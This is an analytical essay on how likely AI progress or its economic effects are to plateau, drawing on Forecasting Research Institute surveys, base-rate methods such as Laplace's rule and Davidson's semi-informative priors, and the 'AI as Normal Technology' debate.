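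| Adoption | AI Digest: AI companies' revenue | None scored | Amodei: share of code written by AI |
| Effect | None scored | None scored | AI Digest: public concern. McKinsey respondents: job cuts |

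## How much probability forecasters now give to slow progress or a plateau

The most detailed current forecasts of how likely AI progress is to slow come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026, it surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. Each respondent divided 100% probability among three scenarios for what AI would be able to do at the end of 2030. The table gives the average for each group.

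| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 39% | 47% | 14% |
| AI experts | 38% | 46% | 16% |
| Superforecasters | 45% | 42% | 13% |
| Public | 41% | 41% | 18% |

The groups' overall forecasts were similar, but members of each group disagreed widely. A quarter of the economists gave the slow scenario 17% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more.

The sample is also unusual because only 147 of the 4,866 invited experts finished the survey, which took eight hours on average. Only two of the 69 economists came from the list of especially well-known ones. The researchers reweighted the economists by experience and continent, which changed the results little, but such adjustments can't correct for differences in opinion between people willing to spend a working day forecasting AI and everyone else.

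A second survey found much lower probabilities for slow progress. In February 2026 the institute put the same scenarios to LEAP, its standing panel. The median economist gave the slow scenario 25%, compared with 40% in the first survey, and the median superforecaster gave it 26%, compared with 41%. The median economist gave the rapid scenario 20%, twice the figure in the first survey. Different people answered the two surveys, so the gap doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind, but it does show that the 39% is not a settled expert view.

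### What the slow scenario describes

The slow scenario is not a plateau. It describes systems well beyond those of 2025, as the table of abridged descriptions shows.

| Area | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | AI reviews the literature as well as a capable PhD student but rarely solves hard problems in new ways | Automated laboratories with human assistants quickly improve things like solar cells | Research that used to take years takes days, weeks or months |
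| Freelance software jobs | AI can do about half of those that take an experienced person eight hours | AI can do almost all of those that take up to five days | No human freelancer can do better than AI |
| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels that a mainstream publisher would release after normal editing | Novels good enough for a Pulitzer Prize |
| Cars | No car can drive itself everywhere | Robotaxis can go anywhere a human driver can | Robotaxis also drive off-road and are 99.9% safer than human drivers |
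| Household robots | In some homes, a robot can make coffee and load a dishwasher, slowly and with occasional help | A robot can do this in any American home as fast as most people | A robot can do this in any home in the world, and fix the plumbing |

The descriptions cover only capability, so a machine counts even if nobody is allowed to use it. But it must cost no more than paying a suitable professional for the same time, and it must normally be at least as reliable as that professional.

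In August 2025, shortly before the survey began, GPT-5 had a 50% success rate on tasks that take people 2 hours 17 minutes. The eight-hour jobs in the slow scenario are about 3.5 times as long. No household robot met the scenario's conditions at that time.

Respondents who expected AI to stop improving altogether had to assign the probability of that outcome to the slow scenario, because it was the closest of the three. The slow share therefore combines the probability of a plateau with the probability of modest further progress. It is roughly an upper limit on the probability these groups gave to a plateau, but the surveys don't show how much lower the plateau probability was.

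AI has since reached or passed several parts of the slow scenario:

- **Software.** METR estimated early in 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours at a 50% success rate. That meets the eight-hour condition on METR's tasks, but freelance jobs are messier, so it may not meet the condition in the scenario.
- **Science.** AI's contribution to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis goes beyond the scenario's description, at least in mathematics. Elsewhere in science, the description may still fit.
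- **Office work.** The scenario's AI matches a competent assistant on clearly defined tasks of up to an hour. METR measured a horizon of just over three hours at an 80% success rate in May 2026, but on software tasks, and an assistant who failed one task in five would not count as competent.
- **Cars.** The description still fits, since Waymo's robotaxis work only in selected areas.
- **Household robots.** This part is the furthest from being met. Companies have filmed robots loading dishwashers, but a film doesn't show what the robot costs or how often it fails.

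The slow scenario will therefore best match the world of 2030 only if progress in mathematics and programming nearly stops from 2026 on, or if weak progress in robotics and reliability lowers the overall judgment. Respondents gave their 39% in late 2025, before this could be known, so it is a forecast of slow progress from the systems of 2025, not a 39% chance of slow progress from now on.

### Forecasting how a panel will vote

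When the institute first put these scenarios to LEAP in the summer of 2025, it asked panelists to forecast what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the world. The average expert expected 28% of panelists to choose slow progress and 23% to choose rapid progress (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

The institute at first reported these figures as the chances of each scenario, and critics pointed out that a share of votes is not a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win. Suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 10% to choose it by mistake if it doesn't. Her best forecast of the vote is:

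0.20 × 90% + 0.80 × 10% = 26%

Her answer would be 26% even though she thinks the chance is 20%. At least one superforecaster later said that he had misread the question and given a probability. Nobody knows how many others did the same, so it is unclear what the averages measure.

The institute accepted the point and corrected its report, according to comments on its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. Its researchers defended the use of a panel vote on the grounds that people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and a vote gives a definite result for scoring forecasters. They also said that the error had little effect on the report's main findings, which rested on other questions as well. Both replies are reasonable, but the 28% still can't be read as a probability of slow progress.

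The survey of economists and others that began in October 2025 used a better question because it asked for probabilities. Respondents estimated how likely each scenario was to be the most common choice of an imagined expert panel, though they still had to allow for the panel misjudging the world. Respondents were also shown what experts had forecast in the summer of 2025, which was 30% of the vote for slow, 48% for moderate and 22% for rapid, and this may have influenced their answers.

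Critics' second objection, which applies to both surveys, is that all three scenarios describe substantial progress, which may have led respondents to treat it as the minimum. One critic put the chance of reaching even the slow scenario by 2030 at well under one in 1,000. A researcher on the project replied that "best matching" covers slower outcomes too, that the question was not meant to measure extreme possibilities, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened.

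That exchange is strong evidence that readers understood the same text very differently. The critic's estimate already looks far too low for the parts about software and mathematics. The objection to the options is still sound, because a survey meant to measure the probability of a plateau would need to include a plateau as an option.

### Growth in each scenario

Respondents also forecast average annual GDP growth, first with no assumption about AI and then for each scenario. The table shows the median forecasts. Growth had averaged 2.4% over the previous five years.

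| Group | No assumption, 2025–29 | Slow, 2025–29 | Moderate, 2025–29 | Rapid, 2025–29 | Rapid, 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.2% | 2.6% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.7% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

The economists expected both substantial progress in AI and ordinary growth. These forecasts are consistent, as a rough calculation from their scenario probabilities shows:

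0.39 × 2.0% + 0.47 × 2.6% + 0.14 × 3.3% ≈ 2.5%

Moving 20 percentage points of probability from the slow scenario to the rapid one raises the growth forecast to only about 2.7%. An economist who accepts these scenarios' growth rates could completely change their mind about the pace of AI and still forecast growth within the normal range.

The forecasts for 2025–29 may understate AI's effect on growth because the scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, about a year after the growth period ends. Most of the growth would therefore come before the most capable systems existed. The forecasts for 2045–49 don't have this problem. In the rapid scenario, the AI experts' median for that period rises to 5.3%, while the economists' rises only to 3.5%, though the typical economist's 80% range runs from 1% to 7%.

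The survey also gives a rough probability of an effect plateau alongside rapid progress. In its rapid scenario, AI can outdo the best human workers by the end of 2030. The economists' pooled forecasts for that scenario gave about a one-in-four chance that growth up to 2030 would be below 2.3% a year, which is slightly under the recent rate. That figure probably overstates the chance of a plateau, because AI might reach that level too late to affect growth by 2030.

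The economists were cautious mainly because they expected AI to take time to raise productivity. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, they noted that productivity gains came decades after electricity, cars and personal computers spread. They also expected an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips to offset some of AI's contribution. The survey's design may have strengthened this caution, because the page where respondents entered their forecasts prominently displayed past growth rates.

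Even in the slow-progress scenario, the median economist expected generative AI to assist with 8% of American work hours by 2030 and 25% by 2050, up from about 3.4% in 2024. With no assumption about progress, the median forecasts were 10% and 40%. The median expert on LEAP expected faster adoption, reaching 18% by 2030, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. These forecasts do not rule out a plateau in adoption, but neither group treated one as the likely result of slow progress in capability.

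### Do experts disagree about AI or about the economy?

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people who disagree about AI's effect on growth mainly disagree about how capable AI will become. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute reached the opposite conclusion by splitting the variance (spread) of the forecasts into four parts. The percentages are for economists' forecasts of GDP growth up to 2030.

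- Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario accounted for 78.7%.
- Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario accounted for 16.1%.
- Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario would happen accounted for 4.9%.
- Disagreement between economists about which scenario would happen accounted for 0.3%.

On these figures, economists disagreed roughly 50 times as much about the effects of a given level of AI as about what level AI would reach. The results were similar for 2050, other economic measures and the other groups.

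The calculation cannot separate slow progress from moderate progress, which is a weakness here. Respondents gave ranges only for the rapid scenario and for growth with no assumption about AI, so the researchers had to merge the slow and moderate scenarios. If one economist expects slow progress and another expects moderate progress, the method counts their disagreement as being about the economy rather than about AI progress.

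The published medians suggest that this doesn't overturn the finding. Take one economist who gives the slow scenario 17% and another who gives it 60%, and suppose that both put the rest on the moderate scenario and use the median growth rates. They would expect growth of:

0.17 × 2.0% + 0.83 × 2.6% ≈ 2.5%

0.60 × 2.0% + 0.40 × 2.6% ≈ 2.2%

Their large disagreement about AI produces a gap of only about 0.3 percentage points. Within the slow scenario alone, the middle half of economists' growth forecasts ranged from 1.5% to 2.2%, a spread of 0.7 points.

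A second weakness, harder to dismiss, is that the rapid scenario has no upper limit, so one economist may imagine systems slightly better than people and another may imagine something far beyond them. The researchers acknowledge this but think the effect was small because respondents' written explanations described fairly similar systems. They also accept that their sample may have missed people with the most extreme expectations. Cunningham may therefore be right about the public argument between AI company leaders and sceptical economists, even though the survey's finding holds for the economists who took part.

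### Later dates and larger expected effects

LEAP's members expect a larger impact from AI than they did in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute asked them in the summer of 2025, and again in April and May 2026, how important AI would be by 2040. They answered on forecaster Nate Silver's scale, on which credit cards are at level 7 (technology of the decade), electricity is at level 8 (technology of the century), agriculture is at level 9 (technology of the millennium), and the rise of humans is at level 10.

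Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average barely moved, from 7.18 to 7.25. About three quarters of the experts and superforecasters changed their answer by no more than one level.

In the 2026 survey, experts gave a 35% chance to level 8 (electricity's level), 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. That leaves a 30% chance that AI will matter less than electricity by 2040. They could put the chance of an effect plateau much higher than 30%, because AI could reach level 8 while growth stayed close to its old trend. Electricity added only about one percentage point to annual growth in its best decade.

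The same panel gave surprisingly late dates for artificial general intelligence. The institute defined this as a system on sale to customers that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happened, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

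The date of 2050 is easy to misread, because it leaves out the 20% chance of no AGI this century. For a forecaster with exactly the experts' median answers, the chance of AGI by 2050 is:

0.80 × 0.50 = 40%

The chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s, since the experts put 75% of the remaining probability before 2065.

Forecasters can give late dates for AGI without expecting capabilities to plateau. The definition requires success in *every* occupation, so a single occupation where AI falls short could delay AGI for years. Some people with late dates also doubt that benchmarks measure progress towards AGI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* cites Ege Erdil as an example. He is a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize and argues that AGI is decades away. In AI Digest's survey, though, people with later dates tended to forecast slower gains on benchmarks.

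LEAP's forecasts of the task horizon contain a much clearer slowdown. The median expert expected the horizon at an 80% success rate to be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 and gave an even chance that it would reach eight hours by 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes:

log₂(8 / 3.4) ≈ 1.2 doublings

If those doublings took until some time in 2030, each would last about two and a half to just over three years, compared with a recent doubling time of about 129 days. By that measure, the experts' central forecast was close to a capability plateau from 2027 on.

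Probably few of them meant to predict this. The two medians come from separate questions and may reflect different people's views. The superforecasters' median date for eight hours was 2028, which implies a milder slowdown. Since the panel's forecasts for the end of 2026 were very probably too low, its longer-range forecasts of the same quantity are weak evidence that progress will stall.

### Scenarios that name a stall

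Several organisations have described a stall in AI progress. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures*, written for policymakers, includes a scenario called "Plateau", in which AI reaches technical limits and remains useful only for narrow applications. The OECD's scenarios for 2030 include one in which progress stalls, and the UK Government Office for Science has one called "AI Disappoints". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats a plateau, continued progress and sharp acceleration as all plausible by 2030.

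These documents help with planning, since a government can ask whether its policies would work in each scenario. But "plausible" could mean a 5% chance or a 40% one, and a plateau doesn't have a 20% chance just because it is one of five scenarios. The UK's AI Security Institute describes the timing and likelihood of AI that could automate most cognitive labour as "subjects of live debate".

### What share prices can show

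People sometimes treat share prices as a forecast of AI progress, and AI shares fell sharply in autumn 2026. The PHLX index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. The investor worries that Reuters reported were mostly about profit and adoption: financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the building of data centres.

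A share price can fall a long way without any change in expected profits. In a simple model, the price equals next year's profit divided by the gap between the return investors demand and the growth rate of profits. With a profit of $4, a required return of 9% and growth of 5%, the price is:

4 / (0.09 − 0.05) = $100

If investors start to demand a 10.3% return because the shares seem riskier, the price falls to about $75, the same loss as the chip index. Competition can also hold profits down while AI improves, because customers then receive most of the benefit. Anthropic announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, while chip shares were falling.

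## How base rates can be turned into a weight for a plateau

Surveys show how likely forecasters think a plateau is. Researchers can also calculate the probability from how often progress has stalled before. The arithmetic is simple, and most of the disagreement is about which past cases to use.

### Reference-class forecasting

In 1993 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the management scholar Dan Lovallo contrasted two ways of forecasting. The inside view works from the details of a case, such as the plan and the known obstacles, while the outside view works from how similar cases turned out. Kahneman had once helped to write a school curriculum that his team expected to finish in 18 to 30 months but that took eight years. After the team made its forecast, he asked an experienced colleague how similar teams had done. The colleague recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken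 seven to ten years, but he had not used this knowledge in his own estimate.

The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg turned the outside view into a procedure that he calls reference-class forecasting in *From Nobel Prize to project management* (2006). Planners collect comparable finished projects, work out how far costs exceeded the estimates, and adjust the new estimate to match. British guidance that he helped write told railway planners to add 40% to their estimate for an even chance of staying within budget, and 57% for a four-in-five chance. The method corrects for both honest optimism and deliberate understatement because it doesn't depend on what the planners believe or claim.

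Britain made reference class forecasting compulsory for major projects in 2003. The American Planning Association endorsed it in 2005, but Park reports in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* that it has not caught on in the United States. In *Reference class forecasting*, Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues see open questions about the method's validity and limits, even for construction.

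Choosing a reference class is much harder for AI than for a railway. Flyvbjerg could use about 250 finished transport projects, each with an estimated and a final cost. A forecaster of AI has to choose among general-purpose technologies, earlier AI booms, long exponential trends and technologies that people once expected to transform society. Earlier AI booms are the closest match, but there have been only two or three. There are many exponential cost trends, but most are for products such as industrial chemicals. A narrower class is usually more relevant but contains fewer cases, and there is no formula for how much relevance to give up for more data.

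The reference class also has to match the kind of plateau being forecast. The growth that electricity and computing added to the economy is evidence about a plateau in AI's economic effects, but it is almost no evidence about whether AI systems will stop improving.

### Laplace's rule of succession

When there are few or no past breaks to count, forecasters often use a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If something has happened on all *n* occasions so far, the rule puts the probability that it will happen next time at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). This is the same as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the start of the record. *J. B. S. Haldane’s Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) traces the rule's history.

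AI capabilities have improved every year since 2012, when AlexNet won its image-recognition competition. That gives 14 yearly observations without a break, so the chance of another year without one is 15/16. If that year also passes without a break, the chance for the following year is 16/17, and so on. Over four years:

15/16 × 16/17 × 17/18 × 18/19 = 15/19 ≈ 0.79

The probability that a capability plateau starts within four years is therefore 1 − 15/19, or about 21%.

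A forecaster who starts in 1956 has 70 years of data and, on the usual count, two AI winters. The chance of a break in the next year is then (breaks + 1)/(years + 2), or 3/72. The chance of avoiding one for four years is:

69/72 × 70/73 × 71/74 × 72/75 ≈ 0.85

This gives a probability of about 15% for a new break.

Using years as the unit is arbitrary, and the choice can matter. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, give the example of a region that has gone ten years without an earthquake. If the decade counts as one observation, the chance of an earthquake in the next decade is 1/3. If it counts as ten yearly observations, the chance is 10/21, or about 48%. They recommend a formula that gives the same answer for any unit:

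probability of no break = (1 + *t*/*T*)^−(*S* + 1)

Here *T* is the length of the record, *t* is the period ahead and *S* is the number of breaks so far. The table applies both versions to different readings of AI's history.

| Record starts | Breaks counted | Chance of a break within four years, yearly rule | Same, time-invariant rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, release of ChatGPT | 0 | 44% | 50% |
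| 2012, AlexNet | 0 | 21% | 22% |
| 2012, AlexNet | 1 | 39% | 40% |
| 1993, end of the second winter | 0 | 11% | 11% |
| 1956, start of the field | 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1956, start of the field | 1 | 10% | 11% |
| 1956, start of the field | 2 | 15% | 15% |
| 1956, start of the field | 3 | 20% | 20% |
| 1956, start of the field | 9 | 44% | 43% |

The unit of time hardly affects the estimate, but it ranges from 5% to 50% depending on the starting year and the definition of a break. Some of these estimates are much weaker than others. The record since 2022 is so short that the estimate from it mostly reflects the rule's starting assumption of a 50% chance of a break in the first year. Sevilla and Erdil warn against using the rule when the record is short and there is reason to expect a long wait. Counting nine breaks means treating individual cancelled programmes as halts in the whole field.

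The 15% estimate is better read as the chance of another collapse in AI funding than as the chance of a capability plateau, because the AI winters it is based on were losses of funding and customers, not documented halts in capability. Another collapse could cause a plateau, since progress now depends on very expensive computing power, but it might not.

The 21% estimate does use a record of capability, but its starting year was picked in hindsight, as the year progress took off. The estimate also depends on counting no slowdown since 2012 as a break. Counting just one would raise it to almost 40%. Both estimates cover any break that starts within the four years, even one that lasts only a year, so the chance of a lasting plateau is lower.

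### Davidson's semi-informative priors

The fullest use of this method in AI forecasting is Davidson's (2021) *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, which addresses the different question of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. Davidson defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person, at no greater cost. He asked what someone should believe about its arrival if they knew only how much effort had gone into AI since 1956 and that this effort had not yet produced AGI.

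Laplace's rule, applied to 64 years without AGI, gives a probability of about 20% that it arrives in the next 16 years, by the end of 2036:

1 − 65/81 ≈ 0.20

Davidson rejected this answer. The same rule, used in 1956, would have given a 91% chance of AGI within ten years, although ambitious research projects rarely succeed so fast. Counting months instead of years would have raised the figure to 99%. He replaced the rule with a more general one:

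chance of success next year = 1 / (*N* + *n*/*v*)

Here 1/*N* is the chance of success in the first year, *n* is the number of failed years so far, and *v* measures how firmly the forecaster holds the initial estimate. When *v* is large, failures lower the estimate slowly. Laplace's rule sets *N* to 2 and *v* to 1. Davidson usually kept *v* at 1. He argued that *N* matters most and used four reference classes to choose it.

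| Reference class | First-year chance it suggests | Davidson's view of it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | At least 1 in 3,000; cautiously 1 in 300; optimistically 1 in 50 | Most informative |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1 in 130 | Somewhat informative |
| High-impact technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1 in 100 | Weakly informative |
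| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 | Least informative |

The mathematical conjectures have the best data but are the least relevant class. The most relevant class is based on 11 successful examples, and Davidson admits that selection affected the list. He settled on a first-year chance of about 1 in 300, which gives a 4% probability of AGI by 2036. He also tried measuring effort in researchers' working years or in computing power instead of calendar years. Both were growing fast, so more of the total effort lay in the near future, and his central estimates rose to 8% and 15% respectively. He got 8% when he averaged over such versions and gave some weight to AGI being impossible. Other inputs he found plausible gave results from 1% to 18%.

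The same formula can combine AI's two records of breaks. In 2012 there had been two winters in 56 years, which by Laplace's rule suggests a yearly chance of 3/58, or roughly 1 in 20. With *N* at 20 and 14 further years without a break, the chance of a break within the next four years is:

1 − 33/37 ≈ 0.11

This is about half the 21% that comes from the record since 2012 alone, because the forecaster starts with evidence from the longer history that breaks are uncommon.

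A comment on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explainer of Davidson's report, calls his starting estimate "useless", arguing that nobody can identify a first trial in AI research or give it a sensible probability. One academic reviewer did not want to express such deep uncertainty as a single probability, and another thought the model was least reliable for the small, early probabilities it was built to produce. Davidson himself lists a more basic weakness, which is that his method leaves out all evidence about how close AI has come to the goal.

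He defends the result as a starting point that he meant people to update. That answered the last objection well in 2021, but it does so less well now. A forecaster who still gave AGI by 2036 an 8% chance would be ignoring what AI systems have learned to do since. Keeping an 11% or 21% estimate for a plateau without looking at what drives current progress would be a similar mistake.

### From capability to economic effect

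A probability of a capability plateau is only the first step towards a probability of small economic effects. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a capability plateau by 2030 has a 20% chance. If AI keeps improving, suppose there is a 50% chance that its economic effect stays small anyway, because people adopt it slowly or because firms need time to reorganise. If a capability plateau always meant small effects, the chance of an incremental economic outcome would be:

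0.20 + 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.60

On these figures, AI will probably keep improving and the economy will probably change only a little. One person might give dramatic progress 80% because AI trends usually continue, while another gives an incremental outcome 60% because general-purpose technologies seldom change growth quickly. Both estimates could come from the same calculation, even though they sound opposed, because one is about AI progress and the other is about economic growth.

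The calculation also shows that the chance of an incremental economic outcome depends more on whether continued progress has small effects than on whether capabilities plateau. Halving the chance of a plateau from 20% to 10% lowers the chance of an incremental outcome only from 60% to 55%. If the chance of a plateau stays at 20%, raising the chance of small effects despite continued progress from 50% to 75% increases the chance of an incremental outcome from 60% to 80%. People forecasting economic growth should therefore spend more time on adoption and reorganisation than on whether capabilities will plateau.

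The assumption that a capability plateau always means small effects is too strong, because firms could go on finding uses for existing models for years. If there is a 30% chance of large effects even after a plateau, the total falls to:

0.20 × 0.70 + 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.54

The result also depends on the date. Given 20 years instead of four, firms would have time to reorganise, so a 50% chance of small effects would be much harder to defend. But a capability plateau would also be more likely to have started at some point.

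### Correcting for past underprediction

Many forecasters underestimated AI's progress on prominent benchmarks, so their probabilities for a plateau may be too high. Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability given new evidence, can show how large the correction should be.

Suppose a panel gives a capability plateau a 30% chance. Assume that this is right if the panel is sound, and that the true chance is 15% if the panel habitually expects too little progress. Before seeing any results, an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that the panel is biased in this way. The observer's estimate of a plateau is then:

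0.80 × 30% + 0.20 × 15% = 27%

Progress now turns out faster than the panel's median forecast. That should happen to a sound panel half the time and to a biased one, say, 80% of the time. Each such result multiplies the odds of bias by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6. After one result, the odds rise from 1:4 to 1.6:4, a probability of 29%. The table shows the probability after more such results, assuming each is independent evidence.

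| Independent underpredictions | Chance that the panel is biased | Corrected chance of a plateau |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 27% |
| One | 29% | 26% |
| Two | 39% | 24% |
| Four | 62% | 21% |

The correction is modest even after four independent results, because the observer still thinks the panel might be sound and would only halve a biased panel's 30% forecast, to 15%. Someone who thought biased panels were wrong by a factor of ten would correct the forecast much more.

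The independence of the results matters as much as their number. The 2022 tournament's four underpredictions about AI shared a cause, so together they count as little more than one result. On these assumptions, an observer who treated them as four independent results would lower the plateau estimate by six points instead of one or two.

The argument for a larger correction is that forecasters kept underestimating progress after 2022. They did so on cybersecurity and computer use in 2025, and LEAP's forecasts for the end of 2026 already look too low. These forecasts came from different people and covered different tests, and the later groups had seen the earlier surprises. It seems fair to count the whole record as two or three independent results, which would lower the panel's 30% to between 22% and 24%.

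Many forecasters have revised their forecasts. After ChatGPT came out, surveyed AI researchers moved their date for human-level AI 13 years earlier, and the respondents in the AI Digest survey who had seen o3 overestimated progress in mathematics. If a panel has already lowered its plateau probability because of its past errors, lowering it again counts the same evidence twice. The full correction is therefore appropriate only for forecasts made before the errors came to light.

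Most of the misses were also about speed, and a panel that underestimates how fast scores will rise might still judge the chance of a complete stall correctly. The record is almost entirely about capability, so it justifies changing only the first figure in the chain from capability to effect. Lowering that figure from 20% to 15% leaves the chance of an incremental economic outcome at about 58%.

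### AI as a normal technology

The most influential argument that history favours gradual effects is Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's essay "AI as Normal Technology", published in April 2025. They forecast that AI's effects will come gradually, and they advise treating AI as people have treated other powerful technologies. The title doesn't imply that the effects will be small, because Narayanan and Kapoor also regard electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

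The essay predicts that AI's effects will be slow even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, as a follow-up guide in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology explained in September 2025. People often mistakenly cite the essay as a prediction that AI will stop improving. The guide called it strange that disappointment with GPT-5 had won the essay supporters, because a weak model release is not evidence for its view, nor would a breakthrough be evidence against it. In the chain from capability to effect, the essay's argument therefore bears on the 50%, not the 20%.

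They argue that AI creates benefits and risks when people deploy it, and that the speed of deployment has its own limits. Even when people can access a model instantly, they may not use it. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. They also cite a 2021 essay by Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, which predicted the AI of the following years very accurately but mostly got the direction of its social effects wrong.

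*What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), a talk that Narayanan gave in July, reports that leading models' accuracy on two benchmarks rose dramatically over about two years, while measures of reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An AI agent with 70% accuracy may always succeed on the same 70% of tasks, which a company can then safely hand over. Or it may fail unpredictably 30% of the time on every task, so a person has to check everything.

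Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was about a third of software engineers' work before AI. Even if AI did that third instantly, and the rest took as long as before, engineers would finish a project only 1.5 times as fast.

He expects the last stage, in which whole organisations change how they work, to take decades, as it did in factories that switched to electricity. He says this stage has barely begun, even in software.

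*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, says the essay has significant flaws and fails to acknowledge how different superintelligent AI could be. It also suggests that people like the essay because they want it to be true, but even if they do, the essay could still be correct. A better reply is that past technologies spread slowly because people had to redesign work around them. If AI could do much of that redesign, and the research behind it, the old timetables would be much less relevant.

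Narayanan and Kapoor largely concede this. They wrote in 2025 that their whole thesis might be wrong, and was more likely to be wrong if AI learned to improve itself. In his 2026 talk, Narayanan said the framework was correct "unless and until" some discontinuity of that kind occurs. He doubts that self-improvement alone would remove outside bottlenecks, such as clinical trials that can take 10 to 15 years. But to turn the framework into a probability, a forecaster also has to estimate how likely such a discontinuity is, and can't get that estimate from the history of electricity.

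Some of his supporting claims about capability have also quickly become dated. In July 2026 he said language models seemed nowhere close to the "Eureka moments" of scientific discovery, though he allowed for a few possible counterexamples in narrow fields. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for which, by his account, Claude supplied a key idea. That weakens the case that human-like creativity is far off, but it has little bearing on how fast hospitals or law firms will reorganise.

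The argument is also hard to test over short periods. Narayanan and Kapoor said 2027 would look pretty much like 2025, but many people who expect AI to transform the economy in the 2030s could say the same. The historical case for small effects is strong within four years but much weaker within twenty.

### Amara's law

Amara's law seems to reconcile the two sides, because it allows for early disappointment followed by transformation. Futility Closet's *Amara’s Law* (2026) dates the saying to 1978, but Ridley, in *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…*, says it isn't clear when Amara first said it and that colleagues suggest the 1960s or 1970s. The idea may not have been his, since J. C. R. Licklider quoted a "modern maxim" in 1965 that people overestimate what can be done in one year and underestimate what can be done in five or ten.

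A plausible mechanism behind the law is that people add when they should multiply. Suppose a forecaster expects a technology's benefits to start at zero and grow by $10 billion every year, but they actually start at $1 billion and double every two years.

| Years from start | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $20 billion | $2 billion |
| 10 | $100 billion | $32 billion |
| 14 | $140 billion | $128 billion |
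| 16 | $160 billion | $256 billion |

The forecast is too high for 14 years and then too low. A critic in year ten would have good reason to call the technology overhyped. But this pattern appears only if the benefits keep doubling. A technology that stalls in year ten stays below the forecast permanently, and few of the examples given for the law are technologies that stalled.

A proper test would compare the direction of the same forecasters' errors about the same quantity at short and long horizons. No one appears to have done this on a large scale, and the closest evidence is mixed. In audits of old forecasts, the events that occurred came early about as often as late, including in the collection limited to forecasts at least ten years ahead. Farmer and Lafond's extrapolations of cost trends slightly overpredicted progress at long horizons, the opposite of Amara's law, but they came from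 a rule, not human judgement.

The 2016 survey of AI researchers looks more favourable to the law, but the comparison is biased towards it for now, because a forecast for 2050 can be scored before 2050 only if the event comes early. Robots missed the near dates for folding laundry and assembling Lego, while AI reached the standard expected of top mathematics students about 25 years before the forecast date of 2050. Long-range forecasts that turn out too optimistic will remain unscored for decades.

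Amara's law doesn't define the short run, so it can't be used to assign a weight to a plateau. It is still a useful reminder that a small effect by 2030 would be weak evidence of a small effect by 2050.

### When no reference class fits

Some people reject base rates for AI altogether. In *Import AI 458* (May 2026), Jack Clark described a kind of AI that he thinks could arrive within two years and wrote that "that class of technology has never existed before". Clark co-founded Anthropic and has a commercial interest in the subject, but his point doesn't depend on his authority. Davidson also thought that there may be no past development whose impact is comparable to AGI's. If the reference class is empty, a forecaster has to reason from mechanisms, such as the supply of chips and data or the share of research that AI can do.

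In his best-known example, Laplace used his rule to estimate the odds that the sun would rise the next day, given that it had risen every day for 5,000 years. Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* points out that the rule suits someone who has no reason to favour one frequency over another. Anyone who understands why the sun rises should use that knowledge rather than the count of past sunrises. Likewise, an engineer who knew in 2001 that chips were close to overheating had better evidence about future clock speeds than their long record of growth.

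Davidson's own work has moved in this direction. He now works at the research organisation Forethought, and his page there, *Tom Davidson*, lists a 2026 article arguing that data shortages would slow an "intelligence explosion" but not prevent one. No count of past breaks could support or refute that claim, because it is about causes.

Forecasts based on mechanisms also have a poor record. McKinsey wrongly expected few mobile phones, though its reasons were accurate, and many of the obstacles cited in failed predictions that Moore's law would end were real. *The Triple Revolution* wrongly argued that automation had broken the old link between growth and jobs. Kahneman's curriculum team knew its own plan in detail but still greatly underestimated how long it would take. The outside view was designed to correct people who believe their case is unique.

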